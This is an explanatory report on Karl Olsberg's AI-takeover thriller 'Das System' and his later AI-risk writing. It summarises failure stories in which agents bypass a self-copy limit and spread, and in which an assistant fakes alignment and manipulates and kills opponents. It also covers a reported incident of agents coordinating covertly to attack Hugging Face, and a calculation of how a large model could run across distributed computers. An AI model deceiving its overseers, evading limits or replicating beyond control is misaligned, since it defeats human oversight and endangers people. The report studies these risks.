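# Karl Olsberg's "Das System" (2007) and his later work on AI risk

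## The novel of 2007: author, plot and reception

*Das System* ("The System") is a 2007 German thriller about a program that spreads through the internet, becomes an AI and turns the world's computers against people. Its author, Karl-Ludwig von Wendt, writes science fiction and children's books under the pen name Karl Olsberg. The book was his first novel and sold well in Germany. About fifteen years later, he joined the community of researchers and writers who try to prevent disasters from advanced AI, and he now blogs and makes videos about the subject in German.

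Three terms from that field help in reading both the novel and Olsberg's later work. In an AI takeover, an AI gains lasting control over systems or people against the will of those who built it. Alignment means making an AI pursue what people want it to pursue, so a takeover presupposes that alignment has failed somewhere. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person. A takeover does not strictly require AGI, because a narrower program could in principle seize systems that people depend on, but most of the worry today concerns AIs with broad abilities.

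### Olsberg before the novel

Olsberg came to fiction late, after two decades in business. LibraryThing's *Karl Olsberg*, a catalogue page that readers edit, gives his birth as 19 December 1960 in Bielefeld, so he was in his mid-forties when the novel came out. My Favorite Bands' *Karl Olsberg*, a page on a music site, has the fullest account of his education and career but is the least reliable source. A stray footnote number in its text suggests that someone copied it from an encyclopaedia. According to that page, he studied business administration in Münster, took a doctorate with a thesis on applications of artificial intelligence, and joined the consultancy McKinsey. He then worked as marketing manager of a television station, ran a medium-sized production company, founded a multimedia agency in 1993 and started a software company in 1999. Loewe Verlag's *Karl Olsberg*, from the publisher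 of his books for young readers, confirms the doctorate, the consulting, the television post and several start-ups.

Short biographies on book jackets and shop pages may overstate Olsberg's doctorate. AbeBooks' *Karl Olsberg* credits him with a Ph.D. "in artificial intelligence". ilb's *Karl Olsberg*, written for the Berlin literature festival that hosted him in 2019, gives the focus of his research as expert systems and artificial intelligence. An expert system is a program that answers questions by chaining together if-then rules, which its builders write by hand after interviewing specialists. In its classic form, it doesn't learn by itself. If My Favorite Bands is right about his degree in business administration, the thesis was probably about using such programs in companies. Olsberg therefore knew more about AI than most thriller writers, but the kind he had studied could hardly escape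 human control.

His software company, Kiwilogic, brought him closer to the novel's subject. *Robohelp* (2001), a short notice in the journal *Work Study*, quotes Olsberg under his real name as the firm's chairman. Kiwilogic sold software for building "Lingubots", website characters that held text conversations with visitors. A Lingubot could greet customers, answer their questions, guide them around a complicated site or try to sell them something, and clients could set one up without programming experience. The firm also advertised the dialogues as a way to learn what visitors wanted, which ordinary records of their clicks did not show. Clients included the camera maker Olympus. Kiwilogic had raised 5.2 million euros in a second round of funding from the investor Earlybird, and a larger investor, 3i, had just invested.

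The business magazine *Wirtschaftswoche* had recently named Kiwilogic the best German start-up. This fits Olsberg's biography on AbeBooks, which says that one of his three start-ups was the magazine's "Start-up of the Year 2000". The notice in *Work Study* reads like a company press release, so its praise of the product carries little weight. But it is good evidence that, six years before the novel, Olsberg was running a company whose programs talked to the public over the internet, when few people had ever held a conversation with a machine.

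According to My Favorite Bands, Olsberg spent more time writing from 2003 while continuing to work as a consultant. He set himself a target of a thousand words a day and tried to write them between six and seven in the morning. The site also lists a 2005 book, *Hier kommt Elbot*, as having made the bestseller list of the news magazine *Der Spiegel*. This is doubtful, because Loewe Verlag connects Olsberg's arrival on that list with *Das System*. Someone probably attributed the later book's success to the earlier one by mistake. *Das System* could still be his first novel, as is usually stated, since his first book need not have been a novel.

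### The plot

The hero, Mark Helius, heads a rising software company, the sort of job Olsberg had held. The trouble starts with a system error that looks harmless. Then Helius finds two of his employees dead, and the police come to suspect him of murder. OverDrive's audiobook listing, *Das System (Lesung)*, describes his sudden fall from head of a promising firm to murder suspect, as the error grows into a threat that nobody can stop.

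According to the publisher's description of *Das System* on the reading service BookBeat, the two deaths convince Helius that something murderous is going on in the internet. Cyber-terrorists may be behind it, or the data network may have developed a life of its own. A hunt begins in which his life is at stake, while computers fail and chaos breaks out around the world. Helius is badly placed to warn anyone, because he has the best reason to invent a strange theory about the network.

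Most of the suspense in *Das System* comes from whether terrorists or a network with a life of its own is crashing the world's computers. The answer also determines whether the story is about a takeover. Terrorists would be using the program as a tool and could be stopped by arresting them, but arrests would not stop a program acting for itself. The publisher's descriptions end with the hunt under way and do not reveal the answer, but Olsberg later described the book as a novel about an out-of-control AI.

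### Publication, sales and prizes

Aufbau Taschenbuch published the novel as a paperback. The Author Wars catalogue entry for *Das System*, based mainly on data from the German National Library, lists 403 pages and a price of €9.95, or 18.40 francs in Switzerland. The actor Hans-Werner Meyer reads the audiobook, and the OverDrive listing describes it as a thriller of "Hollywood" quality.

According to Loewe Verlag's short biography of Olsberg, *Das System* went straight onto the *Spiegel* bestseller list. The biography doesn't give the novel's position or how many weeks it stayed on the list, though it lists his Minecraft novels at number 2 on Amazon's list. Loewe would probably have given the position of *Das System* too if it had been similarly high.

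A literary agency's profile, *Karl Olsberg*, and *Books by Karl Olsberg*, from the children's publisher Scholastic, both call the novel an "international bestseller", but the two texts match almost word for word, so they amount to one claim. Olsberg himself called *Das System* a "national bestseller" in *VIRTUA*, a January 2023 post announcing a new novel on a forum for people interested in effective charity and AI risk. His version is more credible, because an author introducing himself to foreign readers has every reason to mention success abroad. AbeBooks mentions translations into ten languages, but that figure covers all his work, by then more than fifty books, so it is weak evidence that this novel was an international bestseller.

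The agency and Scholastic also state that the novel was nominated for the Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis as best German science fiction novel. The prize goes to German-language science fiction of the previous year, as Locus' *2024 Kurd Laßwitz Preis Shortlist* (2024) explains, so a novel of 2007 would have competed in 2008. A nomination is quite plausible, but the term is ambiguous. File 770's *Kurd Laßwitz Award 2023 Finalists* (2023) reports that voters made 150 proposals for best novel in the 2023 round, covering 50 different books. The eleven with the most support, after consultation with a pre-selection committee, went on to the final ballot. If the earlier rounds worked similarly, a "nominated" novel might be one of eleven finalists or merely one of fifty that somebody had proposed. The agency's wording fits either meaning, although people in publishing usually use "nominated" for finalists.

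All of these claims come from Olsberg himself or from companies with an interest in selling his books, not from critics. Reader ratings and reviews on LibraryThing are of limited help, because his average of 3.5 stars covers 46 works and the reviews on his author page deal with later novels such as *Delete* and *Boy in a White Room*.

Olsberg was much more critical of the novel's realism than his publisher, which made it the main selling point. The description on BookBeat calls the novel oppressively realistic in showing how quickly a technological society can collapse, and promises that it will change how readers see the world. The audiobook listing also uses the word "realistic". Sixteen years later, Olsberg admitted that when he wrote the book he had "no idea how an AI could really get out of control", and he called it "highly speculative science fiction". The two judgements may be about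 different things. A reader can find the collapse convincing, with its failing computers and general panic, and still have no good explanation of why a program would cause it. Olsberg's doubts concern that explanation, and he added that reality had since come uncomfortably close to the scenarios in his books.

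## How the AI in the novel takes over, and whether it could

The published descriptions of *Das System* make clear that the program spreads through the internet but are vague about nearly everything else. BookBeat's text describes all the world's computers going haywire, so the program evidently spreads beyond one firm's servers to ordinary machines everywhere. The same text says the future of humanity is at stake but doesn't specify how the program hurts people. It gives no cause of death for Helius's two employees and links no particular computer failure to a particular victim.

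It does not explain where the program gets its computing power, what its goal is, or why nobody can switch it off. A novelist might fill some of these gaps by having the program spread like an ordinary computer virus. A virus runs on the processors of the machines it infects, so the program would gain computing power with every new machine. To switch it off, people would have to clean each infected computer or shut down a network that hospitals, banks and power companies rely on. These are guesses, and the comparison with viruses does not explain the program's goal. The novel may not explain these things thoroughly either, since Olsberg later admitted that he hadn't known how an AI could get out of control.

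### Does technology evolve like life?

Olsberg gives a more general reason why machines might escape human control in his non-fiction book *Schöpfung außer Kontrolle* ("Creation out of Control"), whose subtitle translates as "How technology uses us". He argues that technology develops by the same evolutionary principle as all life. In the publisher's description, humans are the machines' *Steigbügelhalter*, people who hold the stirrup while someone else mounts. Olsberg builds on Charles Darwin and the biologist Richard Dawkins, among others, according to the description. It gives no date of first publication, so it is unclear from this source whether he had already worked out the thesis when he wrote the novel.

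Darwinian evolution needs something that multiplies by copying, variation among the copies, and a process that lets some variants leave more copies than others. The thesis holds only if technology has all three.

Copying is the easiest to find, because people copy designs, manufacturing methods and source code all the time, even though cars don't reproduce by themselves. Dawkins coined the word "meme" for a piece of culture that spreads from person to person, as a gene spreads from parent to child. Blackmore (2003), in *Evolution und Meme*, describes the human brain as a selective imitation device and thinks memes can help explain why it evolved as it did. If Blackmore is right, humans are excellent at copying designs, which is close to what Olsberg means by calling them helpers. But people imitate selectively, and a helper who chooses what to copy has some control over the result.

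Variation fits less well, because mutations arise without regard to whether they will be useful, whereas engineers change a design because they expect to improve it. Wagemann, in *Wege und Umwege der technischen Evolution* ("Paths and Detours of Technical Evolution"), also speaks of evolution in technology but argues that technical products develop according to human insight, driven by people's intellectual and social awareness rather than by the success of inherited traits in the struggle of life. This is a good objection to a strict parallel, but it weakens Olsberg's warning less, because engineers' foresight is short. The people who improved the steam engine wanted to burn less coal for the same work and did not plan for its effects on the climate of the twenty-first century.

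The thesis is weakest on selection. Buyers, companies, armies and regulators decide which machines survive, so technology is more like domesticated dogs or wheat than wild animals. Olsberg could reply that no single breeder is in charge. A firm that turns down a useful but risky machine may lose its business to a rival that accepts it, and the machine spreads even if most people involved would rather it didn't. That seems to me to describe many markets correctly, but it is a point about competition and doesn't depend on Darwin's theory. It also leaves room for laws and agreements. In its description, the publisher praises the argument for its inevitability and then promises that Olsberg will show how to act responsibly towards our children, which would be pointless if the outcome were inevitable.

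Computer viruses fit the parallel much better. Their code copies itself, and nobody has to buy it. Security software deletes the versions it recognises, and the versions it misses go on spreading. People still write most of the variations, but an AI that could rewrite its own code would produce those too, and would then need people only to keep the computers running. The program in *Das System* appears to work this way. Selection could make such a program very hard to remove even if it had no plan and no wish to survive.

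### Olsberg's definition of uncontrollable AI

Olsberg's later definition of an uncontrollable AI covers a program like this. In a March 2024 interview with Reinhard Heil for a German journal of technology assessment, he defined it as an AI that makes decisions automatically and can counter or evade every measure people take to correct or stop those decisions (Heil and von Wendt). Olsberg says this could happen if the AI is more intelligent than we are, or if it has spread through our technical infrastructure like a virus and we can no longer get it out.

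Descriptions of the novel suggest that the AI takes over by spreading like a virus, since they mention worldwide computer failures and a network with a life of its own. They don't rule out that the program is also cleverer than its pursuers.

The definition depends on the measures people actually take, which may fall well short of everything they could do. Governments could in principle stop almost any program by shutting down every computer it might be on. If that would make food deliveries and medical care collapse, they probably wouldn't do it, and the AI would count as uncontrollable even though it could be switched off. An ordinary virus usually doesn't count, because a software update or a good scanner eventually stops it. To be uncontrollable, a program has to respond to what its opponents do, and that takes some intelligence even for a virus.

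### The argument from instrumental goals

To explain why an AI would resist correction, Olsberg starts from a problem that economists study between people. He tells Heil that anyone who has had a house built knows how hard it is to get a contractor to do exactly what you want. You may fail to explain your wishes, the contractor may prefer to do less work for the same money, and defects may show up only years later. Olsberg expects all of this to be worse with AI, which we understand less well than we understand people and can't sue.

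He then argues that a conflict of interest follows almost inevitably once an AI has a goal and can plan how to reach it. The AI can't reach its goal if someone switches it off, so staying on becomes an instrumental goal, meaning one that serves almost any other goal. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because then it wouldn't reach the original one. More power and influence would help it reach nearly any goal. These aims conflict with people's wish to control the AI, change its goal and, if necessary, turn it off.

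The argument needs several premises:

- The AI pursues a goal, and the goal stays the same for long enough to matter.
- Its model of the world includes the AI itself, so that it can work out what being switched off would do to its plans.
- It makes long-term plans and carries them out.
- It is good enough at manipulating people or technical systems to defeat those who try to stop it.

The result is a catastrophe only if the AI's goal is also one that people wouldn't want an unstoppable machine to pursue. Olsberg thinks this is very likely, because nobody knows how to write down everything that matters to us. He cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that an AI may push a variable we left out of its goal to an extreme value. An AI that maximised computing power, for example, might cover the world in server farms and heat the climate. We could forbid that particular outcome,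 but Olsberg points out that nobody knew carbon dioxide was a critical variable when industrialisation began.

Around mid-2023, Olsberg argued on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, that understanding a wish doesn't make anyone share it. He was commenting as von Wendt, and was answering the common objection that a very intelligent AI would understand what we meant. His example was that we use contraception even though we know evolution gave us a sex drive so that we would reproduce. The example supports his argument, but it also complicates the thesis of *Schöpfung außer Kontrolle*. If the products of evolution can ignore what evolution selected them for, an evolved technology doesn't have to keep promoting its own spread.

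In the same comments, Olsberg writes that evolution is "all about instrumental convergence", the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same instrumental goals. Reproduction requires food, attack and defence, and he quotes the novelist Samuel Butler's remark that a chicken is an egg's way of making another egg. The parallel is helpful but limited. Olsberg's AI works out in advance that it needs to survive, whereas a bacterium has no plan, and selection leaves behind whatever happened to survive.

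The premise about planning has changed most since Olsberg spoke to Heil. In 2024 he said that GPT-4 and Gemini were not yet agents in his sense, because they didn't make long-term plans and pursue them systematically. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 showed that this is no longer a safe description of leading models. Self-awareness in the human sense isn't necessary. Olsberg uses the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's term "strategic awareness" for a world model that includes the AI as part of its own plan, and he thought GPT-4 arguably showed early signs of it.

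The premise that the AI has a stable goal is weaker, for a reason found in one of Olsberg's own posts. He writes that, as far as he understands it, when he talks to Claude or ChatGPT he is talking to a fictional persona that the underlying model selects from a nearly infinite set. If so, a goal might belong to the persona and vanish with it, and a thousand copies of one model on a thousand computers might not work towards the same end. A persona could still do a great deal of damage while it lasted, but it is harder to assume that the AI would follow a single long-term plan.

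Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI, disputed the argument elsewhere, saying that intelligence and dominance are different things, so a clever machine needn't want to rule anybody. Olsberg replied in his comments that power-seeking is a "logical necessity" for any rational agent. This is too strong, because an AI whose only task is to translate a letter by this evening gains little from seizing a power station, and an AI that expected to lose a fight with its owners might do better by obeying them. The argument is much stronger for large, open-ended goals, where more resources always help and the work is never finished. Olsberg himself conceded that killing all humans isn't an instrumental goal in itself. An AI might kill people who were about to stop it, which could explain two murders at a software firm, but a general war on humanity needs another motive.

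Olsberg exempts specialised AI from all this. His favourite example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and, he says, will never develop instrumental goals. People could misuse it to design biological weapons, but it wouldn't resist them. He would like research money to go into such systems until we know how to control general ones. The exemption is convincing for AlphaFold, which makes no plans about the world. But it doesn't cover the virus route, because a narrow program that was very good at breaking into computers and hiding could be hard to remove even if it had no instrumental goals. Olsberg half admits this when he mentions that a military system might get out of control and start a world war.

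### Could a modern model live on home computers?

An AI that spreads like a virus needs hardware to run on, and large models need far more memory than a home computer has. A rough calculation made for this report illustrates the difficulty, using an assumed network speed rather than measurements of real networks.

A model with one trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up 2,000 gigabytes (GB) at 2 bytes per parameter. That would fill the memory of 125 computers with 16 GB each. Each layer of the model works on the output of the one before, so each computer could hold a few layers and send its result to the next. If each computer takes 50 milliseconds, including the trip across the internet, the model needs about 6 seconds to produce each word fragment, because every fragment requires a full pass through all the computers.

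Compressing the model to half a byte per parameter makes it somewhat less accurate, but it then fits on 32 machines and a pass takes only 1.6 seconds. The last row of the table is for machines with 1 GB of memory, a common amount in home computers when the novel came out.

| Bytes per parameter | Memory per computer | Computers | Time per word fragment | Time for 500 fragments, about a page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
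| 2 | 16 GB | 125 | 6.25 seconds | 52 minutes |
| 0.5 | 16 GB | 32 | 1.6 seconds | 13 minutes |
| 0.5 | 1 GB | 500 | 25 seconds | 3.5 hours |

Some factors the calculation leaves out would make things harder for the AI. Computers need memory for their operating systems, and the model needs more to keep track of the text it is working on. People also turn their computers off. If each machine were available 99% of the time, all 125 would be available at once only 28% of the time, and all 32 about 72% of the time. The AI would have to keep spare copies of every part of the model and switch between them quickly.

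Other omitted factors would make things easier. While the second computer works on one request, the first can start on another, so a full chain could produce about 20 fragments a second across many separate tasks. Each task would still be slow, which is a serious handicap in a chase but a much smaller one when writing thousands of fraudulent emails. A smaller model might not need the chain. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 20 billion parameters takes up 10 GB and fits on one machine, although it would be less capable.

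The AI could also run on a rented server instead of home computers. A single server with eight processors of 80 GB each has enough memory for the compressed trillion-parameter model, and the connections inside it are far faster than the internet. In *A Mutating AI Powered Virus*, geohot (2026) tells a story in which a small model spreads like a virus and starts a larger one on a rented machine. But the company that owns a rented server can switch it off, and whoever pays the bill may notice it. For both speed and safety, the AI would need several such servers under different names, with copies elsewhere in case someone found the servers.

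## From thriller to failure stories, 2022 to 2026

In January 2023, Olsberg announced *Virtua*, another novel about the same danger as *Das System*, and admitted in the same post how speculative the earlier book was. He called *Virtua* probably his most realistic book about AI and added that he still hoped it would remain science fiction. By then he had started working with people who study the problem. He took part in the AI Safety Camp in 2022, and wrote that his estimate of the time left until someone builds AGI had shrunk significantly since then.

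### The AI Safety Camp

The camp takes place online. People propose AI safety research projects, others apply to join them, and each team works part-time for about three months before presenting its results. The 2023 edition ran from 4 March to 18 June, and AI Safety Camp (2023) asked team members for at least ten hours a week. Some projects were open to people with no experience of machine learning. The organisers couldn't promise to pay anyone, because a grant had fallen through. The camp has continued since then and invited proposals for an edition from January to April 2026.

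A novelist could therefore take part without being a researcher. Olsberg's shorter timeline is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because the camp's organizers already take the danger seriously and most participants probably do too. The camp was also not the only influence on him. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a few weeks before his post. In 2023, he wrote on his English website that he had followed AI for almost 40 years and had never seen anything like the current surge, and that an AI smarter than humans might be only a few years away.

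### *Virtua*

Aufbau Taschenbuch, the publisher of *Das System*, brought out the German edition of Olsberg's novel *Virtua* in 2023 with a subtitle that means "AI: Control Is an Illusion". Its hero, a psychologist named Daniel, gets an unexpected job offer from the Berlin subsidiary of Mental Systems, one of the world's leading technology companies. The firm is racing to build the first AGI, and its AI, Virtua, seems to have put it in the lead. Some of the staff doubt that management should trust Virtua. Then a hacker attack appears to destroy years of research, the head of the safety team goes missing, and Daniel tries to find out what happened.

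Both novels start in a software company with what looks like a crime, and the culprit may be human. The danger in *Das System* comes from somewhere in the network, while in *Virtua* it is a product that a firm builds deliberately and in a hurry. A reader posting as blf particularly liked how the race gradually leads the project head to cut back on safety.

Virtua also gets its way by manipulating people's feelings. Under the name Juna, it talks to a character called Jerry through the chat service Unlife. At about the time Olsberg announced the book, a LessWrong user called blaked described how a chatbot had "hacked his mind", and Olsberg pointed out that this was much like what happens to Jerry. Blaked's account suggests that an AI wouldn't need to be an AGI to gain a strong hold over somebody, though one man's story can't show that the chatbot was pursuing a plan.

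The same chats led to the best objection to the plot. Jerry meets Juna before Mental Systems has launched Virtua, so blf asked whether the AI already had some limited connection to the outside world. Olsberg replied that he hadn't thought it through and that readers could regard it as a logical flaw. He had since thought of an explanation, which he planned to add to a revised version. Another reader, mesaoptimizer, wondered why an AI that could reach Unlife didn't also trick an employee into giving it internet access, so it could save a copy of itself elsewhere. This matters more than most plot holes because Olsberg said he hadn't known in 2007 how an AI would get out.

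A reader called quetzal_rainbow objected to the book's pessimism, arguing that it was unwise to teach readers that alignment is unsolvable by having the most reasonable characters say so. Olsberg accepted the point but said he had made the book dark on purpose. He was deeply sceptical that anyone could make an uncontrollable AI "provably beneficial", even in theory. quetzal_rainbow replied that even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism, calls alignment incredibly hard rather than impossible. Olsberg said that he wasn't claiming impossibility either and that his characters didn't necessarily speak for him. He was sure only that not building an uncontrollable AI would be much easier than aligning one, at least in the short term.

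Olsberg later explained why he didn't think it mattered much whether alignment was impossible. Commenting under his real name, von Wendt, he compared AI developers to people who throw more and more enriched uranium into a bucket to see what happens. He argued that if nobody has found a way to contain the reaction, they should stop, whether or not such a way exists. He also doubted that a mathematical proof would change many minds, because a company's chief executive could always tell a senator that its assumptions didn't apply to the company's system. This is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't quite address quetzal_rainbow's complaint about what readers would take away from the novel. Someone who finishes it believing that alignment is hopeless might give up on the subject. Olsberg had tried to prevent that by giving his own view in an epilogue.

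The comments were otherwise warm, but most of the commenters were already worried about AI. The commenter mesaoptimizer was delighted by how many AI safety ideas the book contained, and would recommend it to people interested in the field but not ready for the technical work. They thought it wasn't technical enough to persuade engineers who believed that training a model on human feedback was enough to align it.

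### Mapping the ways to lose control

For the 2023 camp, Olsberg proposed and led his own project, in which the team would write failure stories: short, detailed pieces of fiction that show step by step how people could lose control over an AI. He later told a reader that he was partly inspired by accounts of how two 1983 films, *WarGames* and *The Day After*, had changed Ronald Reagan's mind about cyberattacks and nuclear war.

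The team began by mapping possible disasters in *Paths to failure* (O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues, 2023). They assumed that a sufficiently advanced AI would probably be uncontrollable in Olsberg's sense, so the map could show how control might be lost but not how likely that was. AI Safety Camp (2023) later reported the team's conclusion that an uncontrollable AI wouldn't necessarily have to be an AGI or a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work).

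Olsberg and five others then turned two of the paths into stories. His co-authors were Sofia Bharadia, Peter Drotos, Artem Korotkov and two people who signed with their forum names, mespa and mruwnik.

### *Agentic Mess*

The first story, *Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)* (von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues, 2023), came out on 6 June 2023 and is about amateurs. It starts from AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two real programs from that spring that tried to turn a language model such as GPT-4 into an agent that acts by itself. Both were open-source, so anyone could download and change them.

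An agent of this kind is mostly a script that sends the model a series of written requests. Each request contains the task, the context and a list of available tools. The model replies with the name of a tool and the details needed to use it, and the script carries out the action and sends the next request. The paper calls this sequence the core loop. An agent that can rewrite its loop and add new tools may become more capable even though the model behind it never changes.

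In the story, thousands of specialised agents soon offer financial advice, language lessons and virtual friendship. They pass tasks to each other through "router" agents and marketplaces, and some take payment in cryptocurrency. One small group of developers then builds an agent that improves itself. They give it the goal of raising its average score on a set of tests, including chess, mathematics and describing pictures. Most of the developers think fears about AI are exaggerated, but one imagines the agent might copy itself, so they add a routine that prevents it from running more than one instance.

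The developers test the agent in a closed environment, where it improves slowly, and then connect it to the network. Its scores jump and then seem to level off. The next day one of the developers finds far more test results than there should be, because the agent has copied itself until the server is full. She switches the server off, but results keep coming in from copies running elsewhere.

At first, the routine had stopped the agent from copying itself by producing an error whenever it tried. The agent treated the error as a bug that made it unstable and got an outside language model to help it find a workaround. The developers had built the agent to find and remove whatever blocked its progress, but had given it no way to tell a fault from a prohibition, so it didn't need to hate them or want freedom to bypass the routine.

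The developers publish fragments of the code so that others can recognise and delete the copies. Companies write detectors, and somebody builds an agent to hunt the copies down. This helps for a while, but the copies differ slightly, and those that the detectors miss go on multiplying, so they evolve much as bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. When the owners of the big language models cut off access, some agents have already copied medium-sized models to other servers, and others bribe or threaten the people who run them. The agents also fight each other for computing power. Online services fail, supply chains collapse and supermarkets run out of goods.

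The blackouts hurt the strongest agent too, because it needs electricity and servers. It offers to repair the damage if people do what it tells them, and most are desperate enough to agree. Life returns more or less to normal, with the agent in control of nearly all technical infrastructure. Some people believe that God sent it. Experts warn that it's still trying to raise its test score and only wants more computing power, and the public calls them scaremongers.

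*Agentic Mess* is closer to *Das System* than anything else Olsberg has written since 2007. Both have crashing computers and worldwide chaos, but *Agentic Mess* supplies the explanation that the published descriptions of the novel leave out. Its agent has a definite goal and takes computing power from other people's servers, and nobody can switch it off because nobody can find all the copies. The agent also avoids much of the difficulty of spreading a huge model over home computers, because at first only a small script spreads, and thousands of scripts can send requests to the same model. The selection among copies resembles the argument of *Schöpfung außer Kontrolle*, except that here the program copies itself.

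The evolution causes a problem for the ending, however. If the agents mutate and the ones that spread best survive, the winner after many generations would have little reason to care about chess and picture captions. Selection would favour whatever helped the agents hide and seize servers. The experts in the story may be right that the agent is dangerous but wrong about its goal. The authors believe that their scenario would end in human extinction, but they chose not to describe how. The step from controlling people to killing them therefore lacks the detail that makes the rest convincing.

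The authors acknowledged that their other assumptions could be wrong. Open-source agents might disappoint their users and disappear, or a leading company might first build an AGI, which would probably stop a rival of this sort. The authors also called their ideas about how far such an agent could improve itself "unsupported speculations".

Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, liked the story but thought that the best systems would always be in the big labs and that the open-source models of the time weren't smart enough to start such a process. Olsberg agreed. The team had picked the scenario because few people had described it in detail, not because it was the most likely. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, recommended labelling the text as fiction from the start. This was sensible, because the story opens with real products and a real quotation and could pass for a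 news report for several paragraphs. A reader, Mati Roy, praised the video version, which an AI voice narrates, and suggested the story for a collection kept by the research group AI Impacts.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Three years later, in July 2026, about 1,200 real OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate with each other, although the company had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two outside investigators, METR (2026) and Redwood Research, counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' secret message board.

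Much as in *Agentic Mess*, agents working on a test helped each other get past a barrier that their developers relied on. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argues that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. The developers in the story fail to foresee this when they connect their creation to the network.

But OpenAI had started these agents, whereas the agent in the story multiplies on strangers' servers and changes as it spreads. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the real agents formed a hierarchy in which one agent assigned the work, while most of the fictional ones fight. The real agents gained no lasting control over anything, so the incident was not a takeover. They also came from one of the world's richest AI companies, as Kokotajlo would have expected, rather than from a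 few hobbyists.

### *A Friendly Face*

The team's second story, *A Friendly Face (Another Failure Story)* (von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues, 2023), was published two weeks after the first and takes place in such a company. In 2026, the firm, MegaAI, has nearly won the race to AGI. Its new assistant, Friendlyface, advises people on their health, careers and marriages. It asks for permission before it does anything, and it may write programs but not run them on its own initiative.

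MegaAI trains the assistant with three other AIs as judges. One decides whether an action would be legal, another whether it would be healthy for the user, and the third predicts whether the user would be glad of it in hindsight. Friendlyface does very well, and testers say it understands them better than they understand themselves.

The safety team worries that models with different goals could all behave well in training. A model might have learned to do what its developers want. Or it might have picked up some other goal, understood that the developers would retrain it if they noticed, and decided to behave well until they could no longer do so. Researchers call the second possibility deceptive alignment. When the team explains it to the chief compliance officer, the officer compares it to a teenage daughter who behaves nicely only when someone is watching.

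The safety team asks for more time, but a rival is about to launch its own assistant. As a compromise, the managers give the team four weeks and agree to cancel the launch if it can prove that Friendlyface is deceiving them. The team finds nothing conclusive, and the launch goes ahead. The managers were unlikely to have to cancel, since a deceptive AI clever enough to be dangerous would probably also be clever enough to pass. The deal puts the burden of proof on the people who doubt that the AI is safe, whereas Olsberg had said in the discussion of *Virtua* that it should lie with those who claim that their AGI is safe.

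From then on, almost nothing goes wrong for the users. Competitors lose data and staff in odd ways. MegaAI fires the new head of the safety team after documents appear containing accusations that he is working with a rival. Days later, one of his colleagues, an expert on the model's inner workings, kills himself. The finance chief admits to sending emails written by Friendlyface, sometimes without knowing who the recipient is. After a year, the directors follow their assistants' suggestions, while the company builds data centres and automated factories whose purpose nobody on the board understands. People who resist lose their jobs or access to their bank accounts, and a few die in accidents that Friendlyface has arranged.

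This is nearly the reverse of the takeover in *Das System*. In 2007 the fear was that every computer might go mad at once. Friendlyface takes over by working perfectly, and the managers hand it one decision after another because its advice is good. MegaAI has the largest safety team in the industry and uses every known method, so the failure can't be blamed on ignorance, as it partly can in *Agentic Mess*. The causes are competition and the lack of any test that could settle whether the AI is honest. As in the first novel, nobody believes the person who gives the warning. Helius is a murder suspect in *Das System*, and the head of safety at MegaAI looks like a traitor.

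Kokotajlo found this story more realistic than the first and thought a takeover by persuasion was much more likely than most people assumed. He mainly criticized it for leaving out hacking and the AI's role in speeding up research. In response, the team added some dialogue, probably the lines in which the finance chief says that earlier versions of Friendlyface developed parts of the current one. Other readers complained that they never learned Friendlyface's goal and so couldn't judge whether the outcome was bad. The team kept the goal secret because the characters don't know it either, but this makes it hard to assess the extinction that the team again expects. Olsberg thought a superintelligence with almost any goal would turn the Earth into computing hardware, but the team hadn't discussed this enough to include it in the story.

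It is now 2026, and the fictional company was more careful than real ones in one respect. Friendlyface can't run its own programs and waits for a user's consent, which the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need.

### The Neopolis novels

Olsberg also kept writing adventure stories, including a trilogy set in Neopolis, a city with a ruthless elite and a very poor underclass. In the last volume, *Ein Fehler im System* ("A Fault in the System", 2024), an AI called Pandora takes the side of the oppressed. In its description of *Neopolis*, the publisher asks whether a complete reset of the city's system would free its people or strengthen the elite. Nick, a young gamer, isn't sure he can trust Pandora, but he also has good reason to distrust the city's owners and the rebels. MegaAI's managers could at least have gone on without Friendlyface, whereas the poor of Neopolis may stay poor if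 they turn down Pandora's help.

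## Explaining AI risk to a German audience

Olsberg runs a German blog, KI-Risiken.de, and a YouTube channel about existential risk from AI, the danger that AI could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In the interview that Heil and von Wendt published in March 2024, he rejected the label "activist" and called himself an *Aufklärer*, someone who explains things to the public. He said he wrote *Virtua* mainly to entertain and keeps the blog for people who want to know about the real risks.

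### The blog and the videos

The blog was running by the time of that interview, and Olsberg was making videos earlier. To encourage another user, he listed his own failures in a comment from about 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posts as von Wendt. They included four start-ups, more than a hundred board games that only his family and friends had played, and a YouTube channel that had 238 followers after a year of weekly videos. He didn't say what the channel was about, so it may not be the one he uses now, and the figure is a poor guide to his present audience. He later designed a simple board game about AI safety.

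One of his videos explains a LessWrong post that he called one of the scariest he had read there. The post was almost certainly Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, which is about chatbot personas that spread through their users. Lopez started from the familiar reports of people who become delusional after long chats, and asked what the chatbots were doing meanwhile. In the pattern she describes, a chatbot settles into a persona that talks mystically, often about spirals. The user grows attached to it and posts texts online that the two have produced together. Some of these texts are prompts, and a stranger who pastes one into another chatbot may get a similar persona.

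Olsberg hadn't expected this to happen so soon and on such a scale. It fits the thesis of *Schöpfung außer Kontrolle* better than most machines do. Users copy the texts, the texts vary, and those that win over more people spread further, so a persona could become very good at attracting users without planning to. Olsberg later compared AI in such cases to a parasite, with people as its hosts. But users can close the chat and the company can withdraw the model, so these personas are not uncontrollable in his sense. It is also hard to tell how much of a post came from the chatbot and how much from the user.

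The video version of *Agentic Mess* takes the opposite approach and dramatises a disaster that hasn't happened.

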